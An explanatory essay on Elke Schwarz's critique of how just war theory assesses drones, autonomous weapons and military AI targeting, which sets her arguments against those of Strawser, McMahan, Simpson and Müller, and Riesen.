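# Elke Schwarz's critique of how just war theory treats new military technologies

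## Just war theory and the case for treating weapons as tools

Elke Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an organisation that seeks limits on military robots. Her university profile page, *Professor Elke Schwarz*, lists a decade of work on drones, autonomous weapons and military AI. This work includes "Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising" (2018), which criticises just war theory, the body of moral thought on when people may go to war and how they may fight. Schwarz argues that just war theorists overlook how weapons technologies shape people's moral judgements about using them. When the philosophers she opposes assess a new weapon, they mostly ask whom it kills, whom it protects and whether another means would do less harm, and they answer with principles much older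 than the weapon.

### The principles

Just war theorists usually separate the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from conduct within it (*jus in bello*). On the usual list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* sets out, a war is permissible only if it responds to the right kind of injury, is waged by a body that has the authority to fight and really aims at the just cause, is likely enough to succeed, does more good than harm, and is the least harmful option that would work.

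Just war theory has fewer principles for conduct in war. Discrimination requires fighters to distinguish military objectives from civilians and aim only at the former. Proportionality rules out attacks whose foreseen but unintended harm is too great for the military advantage gained. Necessity requires fighters to use the least harmful feasible means.

Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse because both weigh harm against good. Killing someone who is about to kill you is proportionate, but if you could knock the attacker out instead, killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing about the threat, while necessity compares it with other ways of meeting the threat. Both involve more than counting deaths, and many theorists give more weight to intended harm than to harm that is merely foreseen. Since nobody knows in advance how an attack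 will turn out, both comparisons must use expected harms, with each possible harm weighted by its probability.

Neither list includes a principle specifically about weapons. Weapons matter because they change the facts to which the principles apply. An accurate missile may satisfy the principle of discrimination where a crude one could not, and once an army has the accurate missile, the principle of necessity may forbid it to fire the crude one.

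### Traditionalists and revisionists

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave the best-known statement of the traditional view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). On that view, states may fight to defend themselves or other states, or to stop the worst atrocities, but no one may target civilians. Soldiers may target one another whichever side is in the right, a doctrine philosophers call the moral equality of combatants. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), quotes Walzer's reason that people who bear arms lose their right not to be attacked "because they pose a danger to other people".

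McMahan is the leading revisionist. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that a person becomes liable to defensive killing by being morally responsible for a threat of serious and unjust harm to another, and that posing a danger is not enough. A person is liable to harm if, because of what they have done, others would not wrong them by harming them.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who defends McMahan in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War* (2011), illustrates the derivation with an example. A stranger runs at you in the street with a large knife. You have not threatened him, and nothing suggests that he is saving anyone's life or has lost control of himself. He is responsible for an unjust threat, so he is liable, and you may kill him if nothing else will stop him. Your defence endangers him too, but it does not make you liable or give him a right to stab you in self-defence. The same reasoning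 applies if a Polish soldier takes your place and an invading Nazi soldier takes the stranger's, though the Pole also needs good evidence that his cause is just, which an unprovoked invasion can supply. Each soldier threatens the other, but only the invader is liable. He wrongs the Pole by shooting at him, even if he follows every rule on conduct in war.

The philosopher Seth Lazar poses a dilemma for this way of reasoning. If a small contribution to an unjust war is enough for liability, voters and taxpayers become legitimate targets. If it is not enough, many soldiers are not liable either, and a just army is permitted to shoot very few people. Strawser answers that liability comes in degrees and that most civilians contribute too slightly and too indirectly to be liable to killing. He would replace the single line between combatant and civilian with several grades of enemy, each with its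 own rules of engagement. This would demand a great deal of soldiers, and he expects technology to help. He writes that future weapons "enable more just behaviour, not less", because they are more accurate, and gives drones as his example.

Most revisionists would still leave the laws of war as they are. Lazar explains in *Just War Theory* that they doubt states would agree to stricter laws and fear that trying to change the law would weaken its authority. Their disagreement with Walzer is about what individual fighters morally ought to do.

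The dispute is also partly about method. Strawser's knife attacker example belongs to analytic just war theory, which tests moral principles with precise definitions and invented cases. Invented cases let philosophers change one fact at a time and keep out the loyalties that influence arguments about real wars. Lazar also points out that such cases usually give everyone perfect knowledge and leave out fear, trauma and soldiers' attachment to their comrades. He would use them only if they are checked against real wars. Traditionalists can use invented cases and some revisionists draw heavily on military history, so the choice of method does not determine a theorist's position.

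### The tool view

Walzer and McMahan disagree about who may kill whom, but both base their answers on facts about people, either the danger they pose or their responsibility for a wrongful threat. The Polish soldier's permission to kill is the same whether he holds a rifle or a grenade. This reasoning leads easily to what one may call the tool view, that a weapon has no moral significance apart from its use and effects. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports that a similar view is dominant among soldiers, who regard an armed drone as "just another weapon system".

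This position is narrower than the slogan that technology is neutral. Someone who accepts the position can still condemn a weapon outright. For example, they can condemn anti-personnel landmines, which most states banned under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, simply because the mines kill whoever steps on them.

The best argument for the tool view is that it separates questions that are otherwise easily confused. Many people object to drones because they associate them with the targeted killing of terrorist suspects far from any battlefield. McMahan points out that armies also use remotely controlled weapons in ordinary combat, so an objection to targeted killing is not in itself an objection to the weapon. He does accept that if targeted killing is wrong, the fact that drones make it safer and politically easier counts against them.

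McMahan uses a similar separation to answer the objection that killing without risk is wrong in itself. The law professor Paul Kahn holds that soldiers on both sides are morally innocent, because they do not choose their wars, and that they may kill one another only in self-defence while each puts the other at risk. A side that faces no risk therefore loses its permission to kill. McMahan replies that this would rule out far more than drones. Soldiers sent to stop a massacre abroad are under no threat when they arrive, so on Kahn's account they could not open fire with any weapon, and the killers could keep it that way by not attacking them. McMahan concludes that permission to kill cannot rest on shared danger. If it rests on the target's liability, the distance between shooter and target does not weaken it.

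### Strawser's duty to use drones

Strawser goes further and argues that the safety of drones creates a duty to use them. He served eight years in the US Air Force, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. He made the argument in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Olsthoorn quotes the article's central passages, and the philosopher Erich Riesen quotes its conclusion in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). The argument has four steps.

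1. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should, other things being equal, choose a means that does no injustice, does not make the world worse and does not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to reach the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
2. Commanders therefore owe a person engaged in a justified act as much protection as possible, provided the protection does not stop that person from acting justly.
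3. Drones give pilots this protection.
4. So whenever a military acting justly can use drones in place of crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability", it has an obligation to use them.

Strawser sees the drone as part of a long history of weapons, from the spear through guns, tanks and planes, that move the fighter further out of harm's way. Jenkins (2014) writes in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* that drones are not essentially different in this respect from weapons people already accept.

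The duty covers only justified acts, so it gives an aggressor's commanders no moral reason to buy drones. McMahan agrees that such weapons are good when just combatants use them, but adds that nobody can restrict them to just combatants and that they may also make wrongful aggression safer. Other moral reasons can also override the duty. Strawser himself thought in 2010 that the objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, were strong enough to override it.

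The words "in place of" matter because Strawser compares two ways of flying the same justified mission, and assumes that the mission, the target and the standard for striking do not change when the pilot leaves the cockpit. On that assumption the remaining questions are empirical, including whether keeping pilots safe leads to more civilian deaths. Walzer requires soldiers to accept some risk to spare civilians, and NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo shows why. It killed about 500 civilians without any NATO deaths, and flying lower would have been more dangerous for pilots but made the bombing more precise. Olsthoorn observes that drones may ease this trade-off, since they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures.

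The comparison looks worse for drones when the alternative isn't a bomber. Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, cites the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who compares the 15-metre kill radius of a drone's Hellfire missile with 3 metres for a grenade. Throwing a grenade is far more dangerous for the soldier, however, and Strawser wants to remove that risk. Hall also quotes Walzer's warning that a well-aimed air attack depends on information from the ground, which is dangerous to collect. Using drones may shift some of the pilot's risk to informants, or to civilians when the information is bad.

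Drones do not always replace crewed missions. Olsthoorn notes that states have used them in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where crewed aircraft were out of the question. A drone strike in such a place means more civilian deaths than no attack at all. He concludes that separating what a drone is from how people use it is "somewhat artificial", because riskless killing encourages operations that would not otherwise happen. Strawser's conditional does not cover such cases, so they do not refute it, but they reduce the share of real drone strikes to which it applies.

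*Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that if killing by remote control inflicts moral injury on operators (lasting damage to their sense of having acted rightly), this weakens the case for drones as a way of avoiding risk. Riesen starts from a similar worry but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if commanders should spare their soldiers psychological and moral harm as well as death, they have strong reason to develop autonomous weapons, which would require fewer people to decide to kill and would spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers and regulators. His only condition is that such weapons follow the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled systems do on average, and he thinks anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones should also accept his case for autonomous weapons.

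### Simpson and Müller on the fair distribution of risk

Riesen starts from what a state owes its own soldiers, while Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start from the civilians on the other side. They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that no one may use autonomous weapons because, when one commits what would be a war crime, neither the designers, the commander, nor the machine is properly responsible. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a child soldier. They argue that adults who arm a child are responsible for the killings that follow, and that people who deploy a machine that is not competent for its task are responsible in the same way.

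They then treat the weapon as engineers treat a bridge. An engineer builds a bridge to a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. The builder is to blame if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years. An autonomous weapon would have a tolerance level for how reliably it attacks only combatants, and the moral question is whether any level short of perfection could be acceptable.

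One serious objection is that a country that sends robots in place of soldiers removes the danger to its own people but exposes enemy civilians to a new one they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller test this objection with a set of imaginary policies for a population of 20 million, two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
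| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is objectionable because it makes a million people five times less safe so that others can be safer. G benefits people unequally, but everyone is better off than with no action. H would be fairer than G, with the same number of deaths, if it were available. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G, with the deploying country's soldiers in the group that faces no risk. H is unavailable in this case because the weapons remove those soldiers from danger but cannot do the same for civilians near the fighting.

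Simpson and Müller argue that the risk a weapon poses to enemy civilians should be compared with the risk those civilians would face from an all-human army. Villagers below a new dam face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they have gained if they are now less likely to drown. The weapon must therefore put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Reducing the danger to one's own soldiers does not justify increasing the danger to civilians. Simpson and Müller expected some weapons to meet these conditions, for instance in air-to-air combat, under water, or on a border where the targets are armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature. They describe the conditions as necessary, leave open whether such weapons might make war too likely, and conclude that governments should regulate the weapons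 rather than ban them.

In this argument, the weapon is a machine whose goals its programmers have fixed and whose failures people can count, as regulators count the side effects of a drug. Evidence that autonomous weapons kill more civilians than human soldiers do would defeat the case for those weapons on its own terms. McMahan warns that enemy fighters would learn which markers the machine uses to identify them and remove those markers. He also raises a problem that better engineering could not solve. If the revisionists are right, the legitimate targets are the people responsible for an unjust threat, and "there are no sensors that can detect moral liability to attack". Simpson and Müller stay neutral on who is liable and use the ordinary line between combatants and civilians, which at least gives a machine something to detect.

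A weapon can also change the baseline against which its risks are compared, since it might lower the risk to civilians in each operation but make operations so frequent that civilians' total risk rises. The dam comparison does not account for this possibility, because building a dam does not increase rainfall.

Sparrow has since developed a different objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. In *Robots and respect* he grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, and that his own argument is at its strongest only if the robot itself does the killing. Riesen denies that it does, arguing that the machine extends the agency of the people who built and deployed it and carries out judgements they made beforehand. Simpson and Müller predict that the sense of disrespect will fade. Artillery kills strangers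 from far away, and almost nobody now thinks it more disrespectful than killing face to face. They see no principled reason why robots should be different once people are used to them. They count this change in what people find acceptable in killing as an answer to the objection, whereas Schwarz sees it as the problem.

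## How Schwarz says technology shapes moral judgement

In "Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising" (2018), Schwarz argues that people reason about killing differently depending on the weapons they have. The reconstruction below draws on the article's abstract, which contains steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, and on her other writings. Steps 2 and 6 make the connections explicit.

1. Technology sets the parameters of moral deliberation in war. It influences what people know about a situation, which actions they think are open to them and what they count as a reason for or against each.
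2. A weapon therefore has moral significance beyond its use and effects, because it has already influenced the judgement that using it is justified.
3. Just war theorists overlook this influence when they assess who is liable to harm.
4. As a result they defer too much to technological authority and reduce people and scenarios to data points.
5. Just war thinking should restrict harm to civilians as far as possible.
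6. It cannot do so unless theorists examine how technology influences judgements about which harms are acceptable.

Schwarz argues that weapons influence what their users see as a target, a risk or an option, and that philosophers use methods that hide this influence. Each claim needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other. A targeting screen might distort soldiers' judgement even if every philosopher had noticed, and philosophers might treat people as data points even if swords were the only weapons. Schwarz often argues for both claims at once because she thinks they reinforce each other. In *Engineering Moral Failure?* (2025), she writes that the logic of the technology and the logic of this kind of ethics go "hand in hand".

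Step 5 is a moral premise, and some defenders of new weapons hold a version of it. Simpson and Müller, for example, require the risk to civilians to be as low as technologically feasible. But their standard depends on what engineers can build, whereas Schwarz's could rule out an attack that even the best available machine would carry out.

### What a weapon does to its user's judgement

A machine that helps people decide can use only what someone has turned into data. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), takes this point from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about computers in the 1950s. Anything that can't be turned into data is left out of the decision, and what remains looks objective because it is numerical. In Anders's example, the calculation would have to treat the devastation of whole countries as profit and loss.

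Screens also influence what people do. Schwarz describes how the red symbol for a new message on her phone prompts her to open it, and how over time she comes to expect the prompt and be ready for it. She thinks military screens may affect their operators in a similar way and make acting seem more natural than waiting. This part of her case for step 1 is an analogy, since most of the research she draws on here is about commercial products, and she acknowledges that there is too little on military ones.

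Schwarz argues that a technology directs attention, and that people find violence easier to justify when the means are sophisticated. She does not hold that technology always pushes people towards violence. In Whittaker's interview *Elke Schwartz* (the misspelling is the magazine's), she accepts that armies can use technology to monitor a ceasefire or to estimate civilian harm before an attack.

### Arendt and the language of medicine

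Schwarz explains her reasoning more fully in *Death Machines* (2018), her book on drones and autonomous weapons. She argues that the usual ways of thinking about the ethics of war limit what people can ask about it. She builds on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, and Archambault (2019), in *Book Review*, traces the argument to Arendt's *The Human Condition*, which separates free political action from the administration of life. People act politically when they deal with others who differ from them and whose responses they cannot control. Administration aims to keep a population alive and healthy and treats uncertainty as a risk to manage.

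Arendt thought modern societies had let administration replace politics. Schwarz connects this to biopolitics, a term the French philosopher Michel Foucault made familiar for government that takes biological life as its object. In her doctoral thesis, *The biopolitical condition* (2013), Schwarz describes how biological life becomes a matter for politics and technology, and how politics in turn comes to treat people chiefly as living organisms.

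Schwarz argues that medical language makes a drone look like an ethical instrument in itself, and that it shifts attention from whether to kill to how to kill well. Drone Wars' *Book Review* lists some of the phrases that Schwarz collects from American statements on the war on terror, such as "rooting out the cancer of terror" and "surgical precision". In these phrases, society is a body and its enemies are diseases. A surgeon takes for granted that a tumour should be removed and tries to limit damage to the tissue around it, so the best instrument is the most precise one.

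The language also affects who gets to make the moral judgement. In an earlier article, *Prescription drones* (2015), Schwarz argues that such metaphors present drone strikes as a medicine that experts prescribe. Few citizens feel competent to dispute a prescription in the way they can dispute a policy. She says that targeted killing then becomes "adiaphorized", which means that people stop treating it as a moral matter.

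These phrases are good evidence of how governments justified drone strikes to the public, but weaker evidence about just war theorists. McMahan asks whether anyone may kill a particular person, and his answer depends on what that person is responsible for. Comparing the person to a tumour leaves that question out. To criticise the theorists, Schwarz needs a different argument, about what happens to ethics when people treat it as a technique.

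### Ethics as a code

Part of that argument is that ethics has become a code. As Archambault reports it, Schwarz means that people treat ethics as a set of instructions to follow whatever the results. In a fully autonomous weapon, the code would literally be a series of commands that the machine executes. She finds the same attitude wherever armies use software to simulate an attack, estimate the casualties and compare the estimate with an acceptable level. An officer who has followed the procedure and stayed below the limit may feel that no moral question is left.

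Here too she draws on Arendt, who observed that people grow more attached to having rules than to their content. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Schwarz recalls that Arendt saw how people's moral outlook can change under totalitarianism. Someone whose morality consists in having rules to apply may keep applying them when they become monstrous. Schwarz concludes that people must keep questioning the rules they follow, including good ones.

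A calculation also leaves out whatever nobody can easily count. Archambault lists the harms that Schwarz thinks military ethics neglects for this reason:

- psychological injury
- the damage to social life when drones fly constantly overhead
- wounds that do not kill, including lost limbs
- the destruction of property that has symbolic value

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, so they become a stand-in for all other harms. The principle of proportionality doesn't require this, and most just war theorists would agree that a lost leg or a month of terror also counts. Schwarz's objection is stronger against armies' estimates than against the principle itself, though it also applies to philosophers whose examples describe the harm of an attack only as a number of dead.

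### The trolley problem

Schwarz discusses such examples in *On the new demise of ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Nuffield Foundation. Her main example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is about to kill five people on the track, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In one later version, a bystander can divert the trolley with a lever. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. One person dies to save five in each version, but most people find the push much harder to accept than the lever. Philosophers vary the details to find out which ones matter.

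Schwarz points out that many of these details are technologies, such as the lever, or a tractor that can rescue the five but will then crush a bystander. Each device affects whether the killing is justified, yet philosophers almost never discuss how the devices shape the choice itself. This might matter because a bystander with no lever would be witnessing an accident. The lever makes doing nothing a decision to let five people die, and the only alternative is to kill someone. Philosophers take the lever as given and ask whether the bystander may pull it.

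This was reasonable for Foot, who only wanted to compare moral principles. It is less reasonable in war, where somebody chose the equipment and could have chosen differently. Schwarz sees the same structure in estimates of "collateral damage", the military term for incidental harm to civilians. Officers estimate how many civilians an attack might harm and weigh that number against the military gain, but they take the attack itself as given, like the lever.

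Schwarz exempts Foot from most of the blame. In 2021 she described the trolley problem as a challenge to think through one's intuitions, and contrasted it with the Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its users decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, such as "1 large man and 1 criminal" on a crossing or the people in the car. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They presented the results as a survey of opinion and told policymakers not to simply follow them, but Schwarz fears that people will still mistake a popular preference for an ethical conclusion. Her more recent work is more critical of the philosophers. In the Nuffield essay she describes analytic arguments about justified harm "from the Trolley Problem onwards" as algorithmic puzzles, and Queen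 Mary University of London's *Publications* page lists a 2024 chapter of hers called "Trolleyology: Algorithmic Ethics for Killer Robots".

### The claim about philosophers' methods

In the Nuffield essay, Schwarz also explains these puzzles historically. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, spread from the 1950s and encouraged people to think of the world as information that a system turns from inputs into outputs. Schwarz argues that some moral philosophers adopted the same outlook. She names Derek Parfit, whose applied ethics she traces to game theory and to expected utility, which weights each outcome's value by its probability. Her other example is nuclear deterrence theory, which assumes rational actors and predictable consequences and then looks for the best outcome. She says a strategist can do all this correctly and still overlook that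 the policy consists in threatening to destroy civilisation.

The history is the weakest part of Schwarz's case. She asserts computing's influence on philosophy more than she documents it, and she notes that Jeremy Bentham reduced human welfare to a single calculus long before computers existed. But her criticism of the method could be right even if the method did not come from computing.

Schwarz applies the criticism in most detail to Riesen's argument for autonomous weapons. Riesen adopts Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk and extends it from lethal risks to psychological and moral ones. The principle also rules out means that do injustice or make the world worse, but Schwarz objects that it doesn't settle what counts as injustice or how to measure whether the world is worse. The risks to the soldier are spelled out, so the soldier's interests take priority in practice. She finds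 the same imbalance in a 2022 article by Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues. The article argues that armies must replace soldiers with autonomous weapons because only beings with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill, and its premises leave out the people the weapons would kill.

Schwarz blames the "if/then" form of such arguments. She writes that they make sense only if ethics works "like a science", with every case divided into variables, and that philosophers choose which variables to include according to their own priorities. The examples support her claim about priorities better than her claim about form. A conditional sentence can express any moral view, including an absolute ban on killing civilians, and the clause about justice in Riesen's principle leaves room for such a ban. The problem comes from specifying some terms and leaving others vague. Precise notation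 can make that harder to notice, but it also gives critics something definite to examine, as Schwarz's own reading of Riesen shows.

### One drone strike, analysed twice

In this invented example, a drone crew has been watching a house. An intelligence system identifies a man who lives there, with 80 per cent confidence, as a bomb-maker for a group that attacks markets. Analysts expect his next bomb to kill ten people. The commander's screen lists two ways of killing him tonight: a large missile, which would kill an estimated four civilians, and a small one, which would kill an estimated two.

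The case can first be analysed in terms of liability and proportionality. If the label is right, the man is responsible for a threat of serious and unjust harm, so on McMahan's view he is liable. Necessity rules out the large missile, because the small one would achieve the same result with less harm. For proportionality, the strike would save an expected eight lives (80 per cent of ten). It would kill two bystanders, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the man is innocent, which makes 2.2 expected innocent deaths. Someone who thinks that inflicting a death is worse than failing to prevent one will give the 2.2 extra weight. The strike remains proportionate unless one death inflicted counts for more than about 3.6 deaths prevented.

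An analysis in Schwarz's spirit begins by asking where the numbers came from.

Somebody defined the category "bomb-maker" by deciding which phone contacts and purchases mark a person as one, though an electrician may share them. Somebody also decided how many false alarms to accept in order to miss few real bomb-makers. That was a moral decision about innocent people, and the drone crew took no part in it.

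The estimate may come from software that counts only the people a camera has seen outdoors, which would miss a grandmother who never leaves the house. The estimate also includes only deaths, so it leaves out the neighbour who loses a leg and the children who have listened to the drone all week.

The designers chose the options on the screen. They built it to match targets with missiles, so it does not list an arrest, a warning to the market traders or another day of waiting.

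The answers can change the result. Suppose the true chance that he is a bomb-maker is 50 per cent and the small missile would kill four civilians. On average, the strike would then save five lives and take 4.5, and hardly anyone who gives extra weight to inflicted harm would permit it.

A defender of the tool view can accept all of this and reply that the principles are sound but the commander has applied them badly. Wrong probabilities and overlooked grandmothers are mistakes of fact, and the principle of necessity already requires the commander to prefer an arrest if one is feasible. This is a good reply where the numbers are concerned. But a commander can compare only the alternatives that somebody has thought of, and if the screen is also the only view of the house, the commander has no independent way to check the judgement it supplies.

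The case also shows how the claim about weapons differs from the claim about methods. The first is that the commander may wrongly trust the figure of 80 per cent, which psychologists could study. The second concerns philosophers, who stipulate the figure when they use the case in a seminar. Students who ask where it came from have misunderstood the exercise, so it trains them not to ask.

### Relational ethics

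Schwarz would still think something was missing if every number on the screen were correct, because she does not believe that ethics consists in getting such calculations right. In the Nuffield essay, she describes ethics as an open-ended, relational practice between people who are vulnerable to one another and have to trust one another. She defines moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility in relation to others. It requires time and room to reflect on one's own position and on theirs.

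This makes responsibility something a person owes to somebody. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz traces the word to the Latin *spondere*, to pledge, and describes responsibility as answering to the people an action affects. The commander in the example has to be able to see the people in the house as owed an answer, which is difficult for someone who knows them only as a label and an estimate. The idea does not depend on the etymology, which proves nothing about ethics. Most people think that a driver who has killed a child owes the parents more than an accurate technical account of the crash.

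Schwarz accepts that laws and codes are part of military ethics, but not the whole of it. She takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that moral agents must examine the rules attached to their roles, especially when those rules conflict. MacIntyre thought that people in large bureaucracies can arrange to know and control too little ever to be at fault, and he held them partly responsible for having become such people. Schwarz wants armies to train the opposite habit. She quotes the military ethicist David Whetham on "ethical muscle memory", the idea that people act better in a hard situation if they have worked through similar ones before.

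Relational ethics does not settle how many civilians the commander may kill. Schwarz says there is no easy answer, and that whoever decides to kill must wrestle with the responsibility and tolerate the discomfort of a problem that has no solution. A commander could do that sincerely and still fire, so her demand for the greatest possible restriction on violence must have another basis. In the Nuffield essay, she finds it in the just war tradition itself. She argues that its early thinkers never meant their principles as a checklist. They held that the blameless should not suffer, that violence should not be the first resort, and that those who fight must show restraint because otherwise nobody can restore peace afterwards.

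## Schwarz's argument applied to autonomous weapons and military AI

Schwarz's general claim about weapons became a more specific claim about AI because AI software can help decide who is an enemy. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, she separates three tasks that armies give to AI: recognising objects, forecasting events, and analysing a situation to decide what to do. She accepts that AI can improve supply chains and aircraft maintenance, but objects to using it to help select people to kill.

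Schwarz expects people to defer to military AI, for reasons she takes from two older thinkers. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to learn what they needed to know in time to stop it. Günther Anders described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside machines that engineers can keep improving. Schwarz thinks that people who feel slow and fallible next to a computer will hand it their moral decisions too, and will lose the skill of making them.

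### From data to strike

An AI targeting system proposes targets for people to approve, while an autonomous weapon attacks without further approval. Both depend on data. Fighters in irregular wars often wear no uniform, so armies try to identify them from intercepted signals, images and records of behaviour. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Schwarz argue that these data come to stand in for the person.

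Software trained on labelled examples then classifies the person by calculating how closely data about them match a category such as "enemy". The result is an estimate, and Schwarz mentions an experiment in which hackers got an image classifier to mistake a turtle for a rifle. Her objection doesn't depend on such errors being common. An electrician who matches the pattern of a bomb-maker cannot know which data counted against him or dispute the result.

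When software recommends a target, someone has to decide whether to check it further. Schwarz cites the engineer Missy Cummings on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People often stop looking for contrary information once a computer has given an answer, especially when short of time. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) apply this to Gospel, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to produce targets far faster than before. They conclude that such systems serve "target expansion, not refinement". Whether they do depends partly on commanders, who could use the time saved to check each target more carefully.

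Renic and Schwarz are not reassured that people still approved Gospel's targets, because the people who approve a target rarely know what data the software learned from, how its makers measured success or how the latest update changed it. Schwarz makes a similar point about the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam. It checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether permission to fire is granted or denied, with a reason such as damage to cultural property. Two operators together can override it. Schwarz objects that the governor cannot warn them when it has misidentified the target, or when somebody has set the limit for civilian deaths too high. The operator has little information beyond the display, yet takes the blame if the attack goes wrong.

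People approve an autonomous weapon's attack in advance, when they choose the kind of target and activate the weapon. If the situation changes, it may be impossible to call off the attack. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes what he calls the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, beyond their operators' control and guided by software trained to find fuel canisters. One missed and killed three people running for shelter. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller holds, much as Riesen does, that the machine only carries out people's rules. Renic and Schwarz reply that engineers train this kind of software as well as programming it, and that it improves through errors, which in war kill people.

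### Killing as a system

Arkin and others argue that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or fear. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes many atrocities, but point out that people have also killed on a vast scale calmly and methodically. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and optimising their elimination become the overriding concern. They argue that this devalues the people targeted and weakens the moral agency of those who kill. They do not object to all organisation, since armies need it and the laws of war are themselves standard rules.

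They draw on four historical cases:

- In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and removed the civilians who might have fed the guerrillas.
- In Nazi concentration camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles that reduced each of them to a category, such as political prisoner or Jehovah's Witness.
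- In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, ran the war by statistics. The main one was the body count, which rewarded units for killing as many suspected enemies as possible, and soldiers often drew that category very broadly.
- In the American drone programme, standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

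Renic and Schwarz look for a process that autonomous weapons share with genocide, though they state that the two are not morally equivalent. They take their account of this process from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman named three causes. Authorization means that people act on an authority's approval without really making a decision. Routinization divides the work into small tasks, so that people attend to the details and have fewer occasions to ask whether the whole is right. Dehumanization removes victims from the group to whom moral rules apply, and can also turn the killers into people who no longer act on their own values.

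Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons. The software's apparent superiority gives it an authority that even senior officers hesitate to challenge. Programmers, commanders and operators each handle one part of the process. The people targeted appear in it only as objects that match a pattern.

The history is good evidence that methodical killing can be as terrible as killing in anger, but weaker evidence that the method caused the lack of restraint. American commanders in Vietnam chose to reward a high body count, and they could have used the same statistics to reward units for sparing civilians. Renic and Schwarz also report facts that complicate their case. Human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, and many accounts describe drone strikes as intimate and psychologically hard on the crew.

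Renic and Schwarz's main argument is about moral capacity rather than error rates. Human soldiers constantly fall short of moral standards, they write, but autonomous weapons lack "the very capacity to meet these standards", because they cannot understand what they are doing or recognise when to relent. Simpson and Müller, who judge a weapon by the risk it poses to civilians, could ask why this capacity matters if the weapon kills fewer civilians. Renic and Schwarz would answer that every system for categorising targets sometimes includes people who are not legitimate ones, and that somebody must then be able to doubt the category and refuse to fire.

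### "Responsible AI"

Governments have responded to such worries with principles for responsible military AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

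Schwarz criticises this kind of programme in her September 2026 essay for *Ethics & International Affairs*. Scholars have for years debated the problem that Sparrow raised in 2007, now known as the "responsibility gap". She argues that the gap remains, while attention has moved to designing responsibility into systems and turning technical requirements into policy. She calls these initiatives important, but they mostly concern whether a system complies with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, and lawful conduct is not always ethical. The word "responsible" also serves a political purpose, because it sounds like a commitment even when nobody explains what it commits them to.

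Schwarz wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. A legal review of one system cannot determine this, because systems that each pass review may together make attacks more frequent. On the Carnegie Council podcast, she also raises an economic concern. Investors in military start-ups want rapid growth, and the companies improve their products by testing them in live conflicts, so an industry develops that depends on wars continuing. It would take further evidence to show that this incentive has prolonged any war.

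### Experiments on AI advice

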